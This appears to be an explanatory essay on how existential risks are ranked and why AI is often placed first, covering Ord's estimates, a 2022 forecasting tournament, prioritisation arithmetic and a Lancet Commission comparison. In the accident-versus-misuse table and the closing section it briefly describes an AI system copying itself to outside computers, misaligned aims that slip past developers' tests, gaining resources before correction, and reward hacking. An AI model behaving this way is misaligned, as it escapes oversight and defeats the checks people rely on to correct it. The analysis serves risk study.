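# Why AI might be chosen as a focus among existential risks: accident, intent and opportunity

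## Existential risks and how one is given priority over another

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Common examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics, asteroid impacts and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Since the early 2000s, a small field of philosophers, scientists and forecasters has tried to estimate how likely each risk is and what anyone could do about it. Money and skilled people are scarce, so the field has to rank the risks, and part of it puts AI first. Whether that ranking is justified depends on how likely an AI catastrophe is compared with the others, how one could happen, what AI's benefits are worth, and how much risk another dollar or researcher would remove.

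Most later writers start from the definition that the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave in *Existential Risks* in 2002. He sorted risks by scope (how many people are in danger) and intensity (how badly each would suffer). A stolen car is personal and endurable, genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal, meaning that a disaster would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

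A global catastrophe, by contrast, does worldwide harm from which humanity could still recover. Bostrom's examples include a world war with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade. He also excluded a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan from existential risks because it would not permanently ruin humanity's prospects. The death toll matters only insofar as it affects recovery. A world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow might therefore count as existential even if it killed far fewer people than a pandemic that left billions dead but allowed humanity to recover.

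Scholars disagree about what counts as an existential risk. Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, found broad agreement that extinction counts, but much less on what else does. Some scholars add the collapse of civilisation, and others add suffering on an astronomical scale. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, use the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord's definition, in which an existential risk threatens "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". This includes permanent stagnation, dystopia and collapse without recovery. In his later paper *Existential Risk*, Bostrom refers to the potential for "desirable" development, which brings a value judgement into the definition. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about a future in which machines run the world and humans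 live comfortably under them, but disagree on whether it was an existential catastrophe.

### Natural and human-made risks

Asteroids, supervolcanoes and natural diseases have threatened people throughout human history, so our long survival is evidence that the risk of extinction from them is low. Ord explains the reasoning in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, an interview by Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020). *Homo sapiens* has lasted about 2,000 centuries. If nature had a 1% chance of wiping out the species in each century, the chance of surviving all 2,000 would be about two in a billion. At a risk of one in 2,000 per century, that chance rises to about 37%, and our survival is no longer surprising. Ord concludes that total natural risk is probably below one in 2,000 per century. The argument also covers natural dangers that nobody has discovered yet.

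Inferring from humanity's long survival that natural risk is low assumes that this risk has not been rising. Bostrom raised the deeper worry that only survivors can look back on a record of survival. If disasters sterilised most Earth-like planets, observers on the lucky ones would still see a long and peaceful past. In 2002 he thought there were not yet methods for settling how much this matters. He still ranked human-made risks above natural ones, because people are now doing things never done on Earth before.

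Human-made risks have no comparable record. Bostrom dates the earliest to the first atomic bomb test in 1945, when some physicists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This was impossible, but he still counts it as an existential risk because people have to act on the probabilities they hold at the time, and those physicists could not yet rule it out. Humanity has lived with such risks for less than a century, and surviving that long reveals very little about how large they are, since a species facing a 10% risk per century would have a 90% chance of surviving the first. People also cannot learn by trial and error, as they did with fires, shipwrecks and epidemics, because humanity could not recover from the first failure. Estimates of human-made existential risk therefore rest mostly on argument about mechanisms, which is a large part of why informed people disagree about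 them so widely.

Some human-made disasters would clearly be global catastrophes, but it is doubtful whether they would be existential ones. Vold and Harris explain that an all-out nuclear war would probably not kill everyone directly. Extinction would more likely follow over years, as land became uninhabitable and essential resources ran short, and experts consider this fairly unlikely. Such a war could also make other disasters more likely. Ord calls something that raises the danger without being the catastrophe itself an existential risk factor, and his usual example is war between great powers. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that present-day AI may already be such a factor, for instance by contributing to an arms race between states.

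### How AI joined the list

The fear that machines might take over is older than computers. Vold and Harris trace it to the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863 and to Alan Turing, who warned in 1951 that people should expect intelligent machines to take control eventually. For decades afterwards, film-makers explored the idea more than academics did.

Bostrom's 2002 paper listed AI among the existential risks, alongside nuclear war and asteroids. It gave a rough ranking of the possible causes of sudden extinction, meant to start a discussion. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, in which someone releases microscopic self-copying robots that consume or poison the biosphere. Nuclear war was second, and third was the possibility that our world is a computer simulation and its operators switch it off. "Badly programmed superintelligence" was fourth. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds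 the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. In Bostrom's example, people ask it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. A genetically engineered virus was fifth, and accidental misuse of nanotechnology was sixth.

Nanotechnology appears twice on Bostrom's extinction list, once for deliberate misuse and once for accidents. He thought accidents were the smaller worry because careful engineers can prevent them. They can avoid self-copying designs, make the robots depend on a chemical not found in nature, or build them so that almost any mutation stops them working. AI is on the list only as a possible accident, but elsewhere in the paper Bostrom imagines deliberate misuse, in which a small group controls the first superintelligence, chooses its goals and permanently imposes its own values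 on the world. He also recommends getting superintelligence early, because it could help people manage the other dangers.

The astronomer Martin Rees (2003), in *A planet on the brink of oblivion*, made the same distinction between causes, writing that humanity might foreclose its own future through "malign intent or misadventure". Rees's *Our final hour* (2003) has a chapter on "terror and error", and in a later piece for Edge he warned that a few individuals could set off the breakdown of a society "via error or terror". He was alarmed by the number of people who might come to hold destructive power. If a million people had access to a doomsday device, and each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of setting it off, in a rage or by mistake, the chance that at least one would do so within a year is about 63%. Rees doubted that the world would ever reach quite that state, and expected smaller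 outrages long before it. Engineered viruses worried him most. According to The Independent's review *Our Final Century by Martin Rees*, he had bet $1,000 that bioengineered pathogens, released by accident or on purpose, would kill a million people by 2020.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) published a single sentence calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority "alongside" risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but no leader from Meta. The statement does not rank AI above the other risks, although people sometimes cite it as if it did. It also does not specify whether the catastrophe would be accidental or deliberate.

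### Intended release, intended harm

Dividing catastrophes into accidents and misuse is useful but coarse, because it combines two separate questions about any dangerous technology: whether its developers intended the release, and whether anybody intended the harm. A release occurs when a dangerous system or organism gets beyond its developers' confinement, whether or not they chose to let it out. A catastrophe is an accident if nobody intended the harm, even if the developers chose the release, and misuse if somebody used the technology in order to do harm.

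| | Nobody intended the harm (accident) | Somebody intended the harm (misuse) |
|---|---|---|
| **Developers did not intend the release** | *Escape or leak.* Pathogen: a virus gets out of a laboratory through a damaged pipe. AI: a system under test copies itself to outside computers. | *Theft, then attack.* Pathogen: a thief takes a strain from a laboratory and spreads it. AI: a thief copies a model's files and uses the model to plan an attack. |
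| **Developers intended the release** | *Flawed system put into service.* Pathogen: an agency spreads a virus to sterilise pests, and it turns out to kill other species. AI: a company sells a system with a dangerous flaw that its tests missed. | *Attack.* Pathogen: an army spreads plague among its enemies. AI: a government builds a system to cripple another country and launches it. |

Two of the cells, accident and deliberate attack, have historical examples involving pathogens. Wiblin and colleagues recount that in 2007 foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a British research facility through a badly maintained pipe. The authorities renewed the laboratory's licence after repairs, and two weeks later the virus leaked again. SARS escaped from a Beijing institute in 2004. Japan deliberately used bubonic plague against China in the Second World War.

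The pest-control virus is hypothetical, but a similar case has occurred. Bostrom describes Australian researchers who tried to make a contraceptive virus for mice and instead produced a form of mousepox that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. If the lethal effect had appeared only after they released the virus in the field, the result would have been an accident even though they intended the release. The researchers then published their work openly. Bostrom notes a suspicion that a similar change would make human smallpox deadlier, so research with a harmless purpose had produced knowledge that a malicious reader could use.

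Unlike most dangerous pathogens, AI fits the lower left cell, because AI companies make money by giving other people access to their systems, while nobody sells smallpox. The central worry in that cell is misalignment, meaning an AI system pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. Stronger locks and better-guarded servers help prevent escape and theft, but they don't help when developers have tested a misaligned system, believe it is safe and decide to release it.

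Some cases are hard to place in the table. If a developer releases a system in good faith and a customer turns it into a weapon, the case belongs under attack, because both the release and the harm were intended, although by different people. If a terrorist hopes to kill thousands and ends up killing everyone, that is still misuse, because the terrorist intended harm, though not on that scale. Accidental nuclear war is harder to classify. Governments build the missiles to threaten harm, but then a false alarm sets off a war that nobody wanted. Bostrom used this example to argue that the line between accident and intent can blur, and added that a state may even make its weapons slightly unsafe on purpose so that rivals fear an accident.

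Vold and Harris add the category of structural risk, in which AI does damage by changing the conditions in which people act, for instance by pushing rival armies to hurry. This could lead to a catastrophe without any single system malfunctioning or any single person intending it. Most such disasters would be accidents under the definitions above.

### Calculating priority

The likeliest catastrophe is often not the best place to spend the next dollar. To set priorities, most people in the field use a method from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *ITN framework*, Holden Karnofsky developed the method around 2013 to guide charitable giving, and Owen Cotton-Barratt made it quantitative in late 2014. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected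 impact* sets out the quantitative version for people choosing careers.

The quantity that matters is good done per extra dollar. Nobody can measure it directly, so the method splits it into three factors:

- **Scale** = good done ÷ % of the problem solved
- **Tractability** = % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources
- **Neglectedness** = % increase in resources ÷ extra dollars

Scale is the good done divided by the % of the problem solved, tractability is the % of the problem solved divided by the % increase in resources, and neglectedness is the % increase in resources divided by the extra dollars. Wiebe (2019) points out in *Formalizing the cause prioritization framework* that when the three are multiplied together, the percentages cancel, leaving the good done divided by the extra dollars.

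For existential risks, the chance of catastrophe can serve as a measure of scale, since all such catastrophes are roughly equally bad. In an invented example, risk A has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe and receives $1 billion a year, while risk B has a 1% chance and receives $0.1 billion a year. Doubling the effort on either one would remove a twentieth of that risk.

| | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
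| Scale: percentage points of risk removed per 1% of the problem solved | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Tractability: % of the problem solved per 1% more spending | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Neglectedness: % more spending per extra $1 billion | 100 | 1,000 |
| Product: percentage points of risk removed per extra $1 billion | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An extra dollar does equal good spent on either risk, because risk A is ten times as large but the dollar adds ten times as much, proportionally, to the work on risk B. If doubling the work on risk B removed a tenth of that risk instead of a twentieth, the dollar would do more good there. If risk A received only $0.1 billion, a dollar spent on it would do ten times as much good as one spent on risk B.

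Extra money reduces the two risks at the same rate only when the addition is small. An extra billion dollars for risk B would multiply its budget by eleven, which is about three and a half doublings. If each doubling removes another twentieth of the original risk, the billion would reduce risk B by about 0.17 percentage points, compared with 0.5 for risk A. 80,000 Hours thinks returns usually diminish in roughly this way, because people take the best opportunities first. A donor with ten thousand dollars can therefore be indifferent between two risks even when a government with a billion should not be. How to divide a large budget is a separate problem.

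In practice, 80,000 Hours adds scores instead of multiplying, with two points for each tenfold increase. On its tables, risk A scores 16 for scale and 4 for neglectedness, risk B scores 14 and 6, and each scores about 5.4 for tractability, so both total about 25.4.

Tractability is usually the hardest factor to estimate. The forum post *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* suggests that doubling the resources might cut the damage by 10 to 100% where progress is easy, and by only 1% where it is slow. An error in estimating tractability can therefore outweigh a tenfold difference in probability. Weiler and colleagues (2022), in *A critique of The Precipice*, complain that Ord's book on existential risk puts great effort into estimating probabilities but hardly tries to estimate tractability, which they suspect differs a lot between risks. Scientists understand pandemics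 fairly well, and much of the remaining work is engineering and regulation, while nobody has a precise account of how an AI catastrophe would unfold. This is a fair objection to any argument that AI should come first just because it is the most probable risk.

Neglectedness is also a difficult criterion to apply. Arepo (2017), in *Against neglectedness*, thinks 80,000 Hours gives it too much weight, and 80,000 Hours itself warns that neglect is a good sign only if others have stayed away for bad reasons. For example, few people work on the root causes of ageing, partly because many scientists think the problem is too hard. It can also be unclear whose work to count, since a company that trains its AI to follow instructions because customers want that may be doing safety work unintentionally. 80,000 Hours leaves such indirect effort out of neglectedness and lowers tractability to compensate,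 which is consistent but makes the estimates harder to produce. Advocates can also make a cause look more pressing by defining it narrowly. Malaria will look more pressing than global health, for instance, because it is one of the most promising parts of global health.

The three factors also describe a single moment, whereas risks arrive at different times. Ord's rule of thumb in *The Precipice* is that risks which are soon, sudden and sharp deserve earlier attention. Later risks can be dealt with later, probably with more money and a clearer view of what to do. A sudden disaster, unfolding in weeks rather than decades, leaves governments no time to respond. A sharp risk is unlikely to give warning shots, smaller disasters of the same kind that would frighten people into acting. Because warnings attract effort, work done today on a risk without them is harder to replace later. Much of this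 is neglectedness and tractability considered over time, so anyone who has already allowed for future effort in the three factors should take care not to count it again.

In *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, 80,000 Hours ranks AI first because of its scale, its urgency and the small number of people working on its most important challenges, which it puts at a few thousand. That number gets a middling neglectedness score of about 5 out of 12 on 80,000 Hours' own table of staff numbers, so the argument depends heavily on scale and urgency.

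Ord doesn't say how much weight each consideration should get relative to the others. Weiler and colleagues imagine two people who disagree about which risk to prioritize. One puts AI first because it is the most probable risk and may come without warning, while the other puts nuclear war first because it could happen sooner and would leave humanity more exposed to every other risk. Both have applied the rule of thumb correctly, so it can't be used to decide between them.

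## How likely an AI catastrophe is judged to be, compared with other risks

The best-known comparison of existential risks is a table in Ord's *The Precipice* (2020). It gives his personal odds of an existential catastrophe over the following hundred years: 1 in 10 from misaligned AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, about 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change, and 1 in 10,000 from natural pandemics. His total of 1 in 6 also covers other human-made dangers, including ones that nobody has thought of yet.

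Ord meant these odds to show only the right order of magnitude, and he did not calculate them from data. "Don't take these numbers to be completely objective," he warned, in a passage that *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes. His reasoning differs by risk. For AI, he told Wiblin and colleagues that he saw about a 50% chance of people building something more intelligent than humanity this century, and about an 80% chance of staying in charge of the future if they did. Multiplying the 50% by the remaining 20% gives his 10% estimate. He gave nuclear war a low figure because he knew of no scientific pathway by which existing arsenals would kill everyone or permanently end civilisation. His climate figure came mostly from the small chance that the planet warms far more than scientists expect.

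Ord also assumed that people would respond as the dangers grew, and thought the odds would be substantially worse if they did not. The table is therefore a slightly awkward guide to priorities, since a risk can look small in it because he expected people to address it.

### Ord's later view

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord reassessed the four biggest risks and thought climate risk had fallen. Emissions were heading well below the worst pathway that climate scientists had modelled, partly because people had acted. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had also narrowed its likely range for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. This made the most extreme cases less plausible, although the climate's actual sensitivity hadn't changed.

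Nuclear risk had risen. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had brought nuclear powers closer to war, and the last arms treaty between Russia and the United States was due to expire in February 2026. The MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45% of the money for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, had withdrawn from the field. Ord expected arsenals to grow, perhaps a lot, which undermined his original reason for a low estimate of nuclear risk.

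Some developments suggested a lower risk from pandemics, and others a higher one. Several Covid vaccines were ready within a year, faster than experts had thought possible. But governments spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic, scientists kept making pathogens more dangerous to study them, and language models threatened to make those skills available to more people.

Ord's verdict on AI was also mixed. When he wrote the book, the leading systems were game-playing agents with no knowledge of human values. The language models that followed had absorbed a great deal about ethics from human writing, were not inherently agents, and might level off near the ability of the people who wrote that text. He also welcomed governments' new interest in AI. But he feared that the race among the world's largest companies would push laboratories into riskier releases. He gave no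 new estimates and said that none of his old ones had changed much.

Some of that reassurance no longer holds. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics by October 2026, so progress did not level off there. He also lists the software that turns language models into agents as one of the main drivers of progress.

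### The 2022 tournament

Ord's table records one person's judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, collected many people's judgements from June to October 2022 in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). It recruited 89 superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate predictions, and 80 experts on the various risks. They worked through 59 questions, typically spending dozens of hours on them, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023).

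Participants first made forecasts alone. Superforecasters and experts then discussed the questions online in separate groups, and later in mixed teams. The teams wrote up their best arguments, and the institute offered money for persuasive reasoning as well as for accuracy.

The institute could not wait until 2100 to pay forecasters for accuracy, so for questions about years after 2030 it used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predict the others' answers and earn more the closer they come. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, found that people who did this well also tended to give lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of superforecasters gave a median of 0.088% for extinction through AI by 2100, and the top fifth of AI experts, only five people, gave 0.24%. These lower figures deserve extra weight if people who predict other forecasters well also predict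 the distant future well, but nobody has shown that they do. Superforecasters gained their advantage in this scoring by predicting one another, and they are a small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

The table below compares the tournament's medians with Ord's figures. "Extinction" means fewer than 5,000 people are left, and "catastrophe" means more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. The AI figures come from Hadshar, the nuclear figures from *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*, the pathogen figures from Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, and the totals from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

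| | Ord: existential catastrophe by 2120 | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | Experts: extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters: catastrophe by 2100 | Experts: catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 0.38% | 3% | 2.13% | 12% |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.1% | 0.074% | 0.55% | 4% | 8% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3.3% | 0.01% | 1% | 0.8% | 3% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.01% | 0.0018% | 0.01% | 1% | 0.85% |
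| All risks | 16.7% | 1% | 6% | 9% | 20% |

Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but they thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to kill nearly everyone. Dividing each group's median estimate for extinction by its median estimate for catastrophe gives a rough idea of how likely the group thought a catastrophe was to end in extinction. For superforecasters, the result is about 18% for AI and 2% for nuclear weapons, and for the experts it is 25% and 7%.

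Somebody might expect such a gap because countries have a limited number of missiles and don't aim them at remote islands, whereas a hostile AI system could keep acting after the first disaster. The tournament's sceptics doubted that an AI system would kill the millions of people who live in very remote places, since it would gain little for the resources required. Others replied that such a system would have many possible methods and might need to succeed only once. Much of the disagreement about whether nuclear war could cause extinction was about nuclear winter, the cooling and crop failure that smoke from burning cities might cause.

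Ord, the superforecasters and the experts all consider AI the most likely cause of the worst outcome. Ord judges AI a hundred times as dangerous as nuclear war, while the superforecasters and the experts judge it only about five times as dangerous. Ord and the experts consider engineered pathogens a third as dangerous as AI, and the superforecasters consider them about a fortieth as dangerous. The experts therefore rank engineered pandemics second to AI, while the superforecasters rank nuclear war second. Ord's estimates differ partly because he also counts futures in which people survive but permanently lose control, which probably raises his estimate for AI more than for engineered pathogens.

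The biological figures are the least reliable in the table. The organisers feared that open discussion might give someone ideas for causing harm, so they asked about extinction from pathogens only in private surveys, without debate. Just seven biological-risk experts answered the final survey.

When asked to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share. The institute then asked them to imagine a world that spent nothing on catastrophic risks and to divide $50 billion among them. In the survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave the most to nuclear risk, with AI second. Hadshar's explanation is that they thought AI deserved less in total but was short of money at the time. Evidently, people can put the risk of extinction from AI well below 1% and still want the largest share of any extra money to go towards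 reducing it.

### Why four months of debate changed so little

*The Extinction Tournament* describes a plan in which the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead the two groups to agree on good predictions. But Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views.

They argue that this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence methodically. It is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms their beliefs, and do so more freely when they are unlikely to be proved wrong soon. Two findings fit that explanation. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

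Some participants gave more mundane reasons in their comments on the institute's announcement. They had argued in comment threads with a dozen mostly anonymous users, other people's notes looked hastily written, and replies could take more than a week, by which time one participant had forgotten the details. Also, 19% of superforecasters and 51% of experts dropped out, so many of the experts were not there to persuade anyone by the end.

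The choice of experts may have widened the gap. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. The institute had also recruited partly through organisations that work on existential risk, which people seldom join if they think the risk is negligible. One commenter added that an expert willing to spend months debating existential risk with strangers is probably more open than most to unusual ideas. The experts' 3% estimate may still be right, but it is not the view of AI researchers in general.

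Different expectations about when advanced AI will arrive explain only part of the disagreement. After the tournament, the institute asked for the chance of extinction by 2100 if AI able to replace human labour cheaply exists by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. Even on this shared assumption, the experts' median was six times the superforecasters'. The rest of the dispute is about what such systems would do, whether people would hand them control of anything important, and whether anyone could stop them.

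### How the forecasts of AI progress have fared

The tournament closed on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the first 38 of the tournament's shorter-range questions to be resolved. Participants had badly underestimated AI progress. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across that result and three benchmarks for language models, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

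Superforecasters and experts both expected cheap green hydrogen and machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air to arrive much sooner than they did, so they were not underestimating technology in general. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both did worse than a simple rule that predicted no change. That rule works well when most questions are about rare or slow events, but poorly for a technology that is changing quickly. Superforecasters may have brought some of this habit of expecting little change to their AI forecasts.

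Todd's scoring covers a later period and mostly different forecasts, many of them from a newer panel run by the same institute. Superforecasters and the general public again did worst. AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace of progress, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but they passed that figure by July. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% in September.

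Some forecasts of AI progress were close. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast in one survey for the 2025 FrontierMath score was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The same respondents underestimated the score on a test of hacking skills by 20 percentage points.

Superforecasters' own answers give only limited support to the conclusion that they are wrong about extinction as well. A superforecaster who put the chance of extinction at 0.225% in 2022, and is now certain that AI able to replace human labour will exist by 2070, should move to about 1% based on the group's conditional forecast. This is a large increase, but still below the experts' original figure. The estimate might go higher if the superforecaster now expects such AI much sooner than 2070, because safety research would have less time to catch up.

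The institute also found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their views of the long-term risks. The superforecasters' poor record on AI progress is a good reason to doubt their forecasts of how fast the technology will advance. It is a weaker reason to doubt their forecasts of what happens once the technology arrives, and it doesn't show that the experts' 3% estimate was right.

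Some people who work with the newest systems give much higher figures. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, estimated that AI has a more than 10% chance of wiping out humanity within ten years. *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026) points out that this is over three times what the tournament's AI experts gave for the rest of the century. Hubinger knows unreleased models and their failures better than almost anyone who took part in the 2022 tournament. He also chose a career in preventing such failures, which people who think the danger is slight rarely do. His estimate is one informed opinion and shouldn't be treated as a measurement.

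### Numbers without a base rate

Insurers can price house fires because houses burn down every year. AI catastrophes, like other human-made existential risks, have no such record from which to calculate a base rate, so critics doubt that an estimate like 1 in 10 is based on anything more than a feeling.

Critics of these estimates can point to how widely they vary. James Fodor, who published a critical review of *The Precipice*, put the risk from AI by 2120 at 0.0005%, which is 20,000 times lower than Ord's 10%. Even if Ord's numbers are meant to show only the right order of magnitude, Fodor's estimate is more than four orders of magnitude lower. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* adds the worry that readers will anchor on Ord's figures, so that later estimates cluster around 10%.

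The wording of a question can matter even more. When the institute asked members of the public for odds ("1 in so many") instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower. One of its employees, commenting in a personal capacity, thought the effect was probably smaller in the tournament, since superforecasters are used to probabilities and most experts had already thought about the subject. That is plausible, but an effect a thousand times weaker would still reduce an estimate of 3% to 0.003%.

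However, a base rate helps less than the objection suggests, because even with a historical record, forecasts can depend mostly on judgement about how the present differs from the past. Using the long history of plagues, the tournament's teams mostly put the yearly chance of a pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity at 0.3 to 0.35%, which implies roughly a 20 to 24% chance by 2100. Yet the median forecast for a natural pathogen killing that many people was 3.63% among superforecasters and 8.14% among biological-risk experts. Forecasters had adjusted the historical rate sharply downward, mainly because of modern medicine, and they also disagreed about which centuries to count.

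The best reply to the critics is that people who refuse to give a number still have to act. A government that spends nothing on a risk is treating it as negligible, whether or not it has written down a probability. Words can also hide disagreement, because Fodor and the tournament's experts could both call the risk "small" while differing by a factor of 6,000. Numbers make it easier to see where people disagree. Ord's 10% is the product of a 50% chance that superhuman AI arrives and a 20% chance that people then lose control. A reader who raises the chance of arrival to 95% but keeps the 20% gets 19%. Another who keeps the 50% but lowers the chance of losing control to 1% gets 0.5%, close to the superforecasters' estimate. Most of the gap between these two readers comes from their disagreement about control.

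This reply justifies making estimates, but it doesn't make them reliable. The ranking of the risks is more trustworthy than their estimated sizes. The institute found that people who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for nuclear and biological risks, which suggests that general temperament explains much of the variation. Comparing each person's estimates with one another removes some of that effect. Superforecasters and experts differ eightfold on the risk of extinction from AI, yet both put it at about five times the risk from nuclear weapons. The comparison with engineered pathogens is much less reliable, because the experts put the risk from AI only three times higher and that figure depends on seven people.

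### AI beside ordinary illness

In October 2026, the Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health, a group of dozens of scientists, named 17 threats. It gave special status to two that could cause human extinction by 2100: nuclear conflict followed by famine, and malicious AI, including the use of AI to make biological weapons. *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (Dockrill, 2026) lists the other 15, which include smoking, air pollution, climate change, natural pandemics, income inequality and obesity. The commission left out asteroids and supervolcanoes because it considered them too unlikely this century. It also excluded mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules, because nobody has made any and it is too early to quantify the danger.

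The commission took its estimates of the chance of extinction through AI from the 2022 tournament, rounding the superforecasters' figure to 0.4% and giving 3% for the AI specialists. Those forecasts were four years old when the commission used them. They were also broader than the commission's category of malicious use, because they covered extinction caused by AI in any way, including accidents.

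The Lancet Commission measured threats in disability-adjusted life-years (DALYs), each of which is one year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. The World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission* explains that the commission took the difference between a plausible best and a plausible worst scenario for each threat from 2025 to 2100. Obesity ranked highest, at 23.1 billion avoidable DALYs, a figure that includes poor diet and lack of exercise. The Covid pandemic caused about half a billion DALYs.

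Extinction can be roughly measured on the same scale. About 8 billion people are alive, and if they have 40 years left on average, killing all of them would mean losing 320 billion life-years. The superforecasters' 0.4% chance of that gives an expected loss of 1.3 billion life-years, which is just above the commission's threshold of one billion for a major threat and far below obesity. A 3% chance gives an expected loss of 9.6 billion, and Hubinger's 10% gives 32 billion. AI would match obesity at a risk of about 7%.

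Disasters short of extinction also matter on this scale. The next table applies the tournament's unrounded medians to the same 320 billion life-years, first for extinction alone and then with catastrophes added, assuming each kills exactly a tenth of humanity.

| Expected loss, in billions of life-years | Superforecasters: extinction only | Superforecasters: with lesser catastrophes | Experts: extinction only | Experts: with lesser catastrophes |
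|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1.2 | 1.8 | 9.6 | 12.5 |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 4.1 |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.03 | 0.3 | 3.2 | 3.8 |

By the superforecasters' figures, AI's large lead over nuclear weapons nearly disappears when catastrophes short of extinction are included. This assumes that those catastrophes kill a tenth of humanity, the minimum under the tournament's definition. If they killed more than about 14% on average, nuclear weapons would rank above AI. By the experts' figures, AI stays ahead, with about three times the expected loss from nuclear weapons.

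These numbers are only roughly comparable with the commission's. The 23.1 billion for obesity is the harm that better policy could prevent, whereas the 9.6 billion is the whole expected loss from extinction through AI. If the best achievable policy reduced the risk from 3% to 2%, the avoidable loss would be 3.2 billion. The calculation also assumes that everyone dies today. If the disaster came in 2070, most people now alive would already have lived most of their remaining years, but it would also kill people born in the meantime, whom the 320 billion omits. Hubinger's figure fits the assumption of immediate extinction better because it concerns the next ten years.

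The estimated risk also depends on which average is used. Suppose five forecasters put the risk at 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.4%, 2% and 20%. Their median is 0.4% and their mean is 4.5%, so using the mean instead of the median raises the expected loss from 1.3 billion life-years to 14.4 billion. The median keeps one wild guess from distorting the result, but it also ignores how high the highest estimates are, which could be a serious error if one of them is right.

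The calculation so far takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist or will exist anyway. An impersonal view also counts the value of future people whose existence depends on our choices, and extinction would prevent all of them from living. If humanity would otherwise continue at 8 billion people for another thousand years, extinction would lose 8 trillion life-years, and a 0.4% chance of it would be an expected loss of 32 billion. At that risk, the expected loss would match obesity's 23.1 billion if humanity would otherwise last about 720 years.

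Counting future people also changes how the catastrophes compare. A war that killed a tenth of humanity would be a small loss compared with the thousands of years of civilisation that could follow a recovery. The lesser catastrophes that almost close the gap between nuclear weapons and AI would therefore count for little unless they prevented recovery, and AI would again be about five times as bad as nuclear weapons on the superforecasters' figures.

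## Catastrophes from AI that nobody intends

The tournament's figures for AI cover accidents and attacks together. An accidental catastrophe would probably happen in five steps:

1. Training gives an AI system aims that its developers did not intend.
2. The developers' tests fail to show this.
3. The system gains access to computers, money and people, and influence over decisions.
4. It acts on the unintended aims.
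5. People try to correct it too late.

Developers shape an AI system's aims indirectly, by rewarding outputs that score well. Training then strengthens whatever produced the high scores. Sometimes developers reward the wrong thing. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a system that was supposed to stack a red toy brick on a blue one. Its developers rewarded it for the height of the red brick's top, so it stood the red brick on its end instead. In other cases the reward is right, but the system learns a different aim that happens to earn it. One game-playing system learned to open chests with keys, but it also learned to collect keys for their own sake. Where keys were plentiful, it gathered them and ignored the chests.

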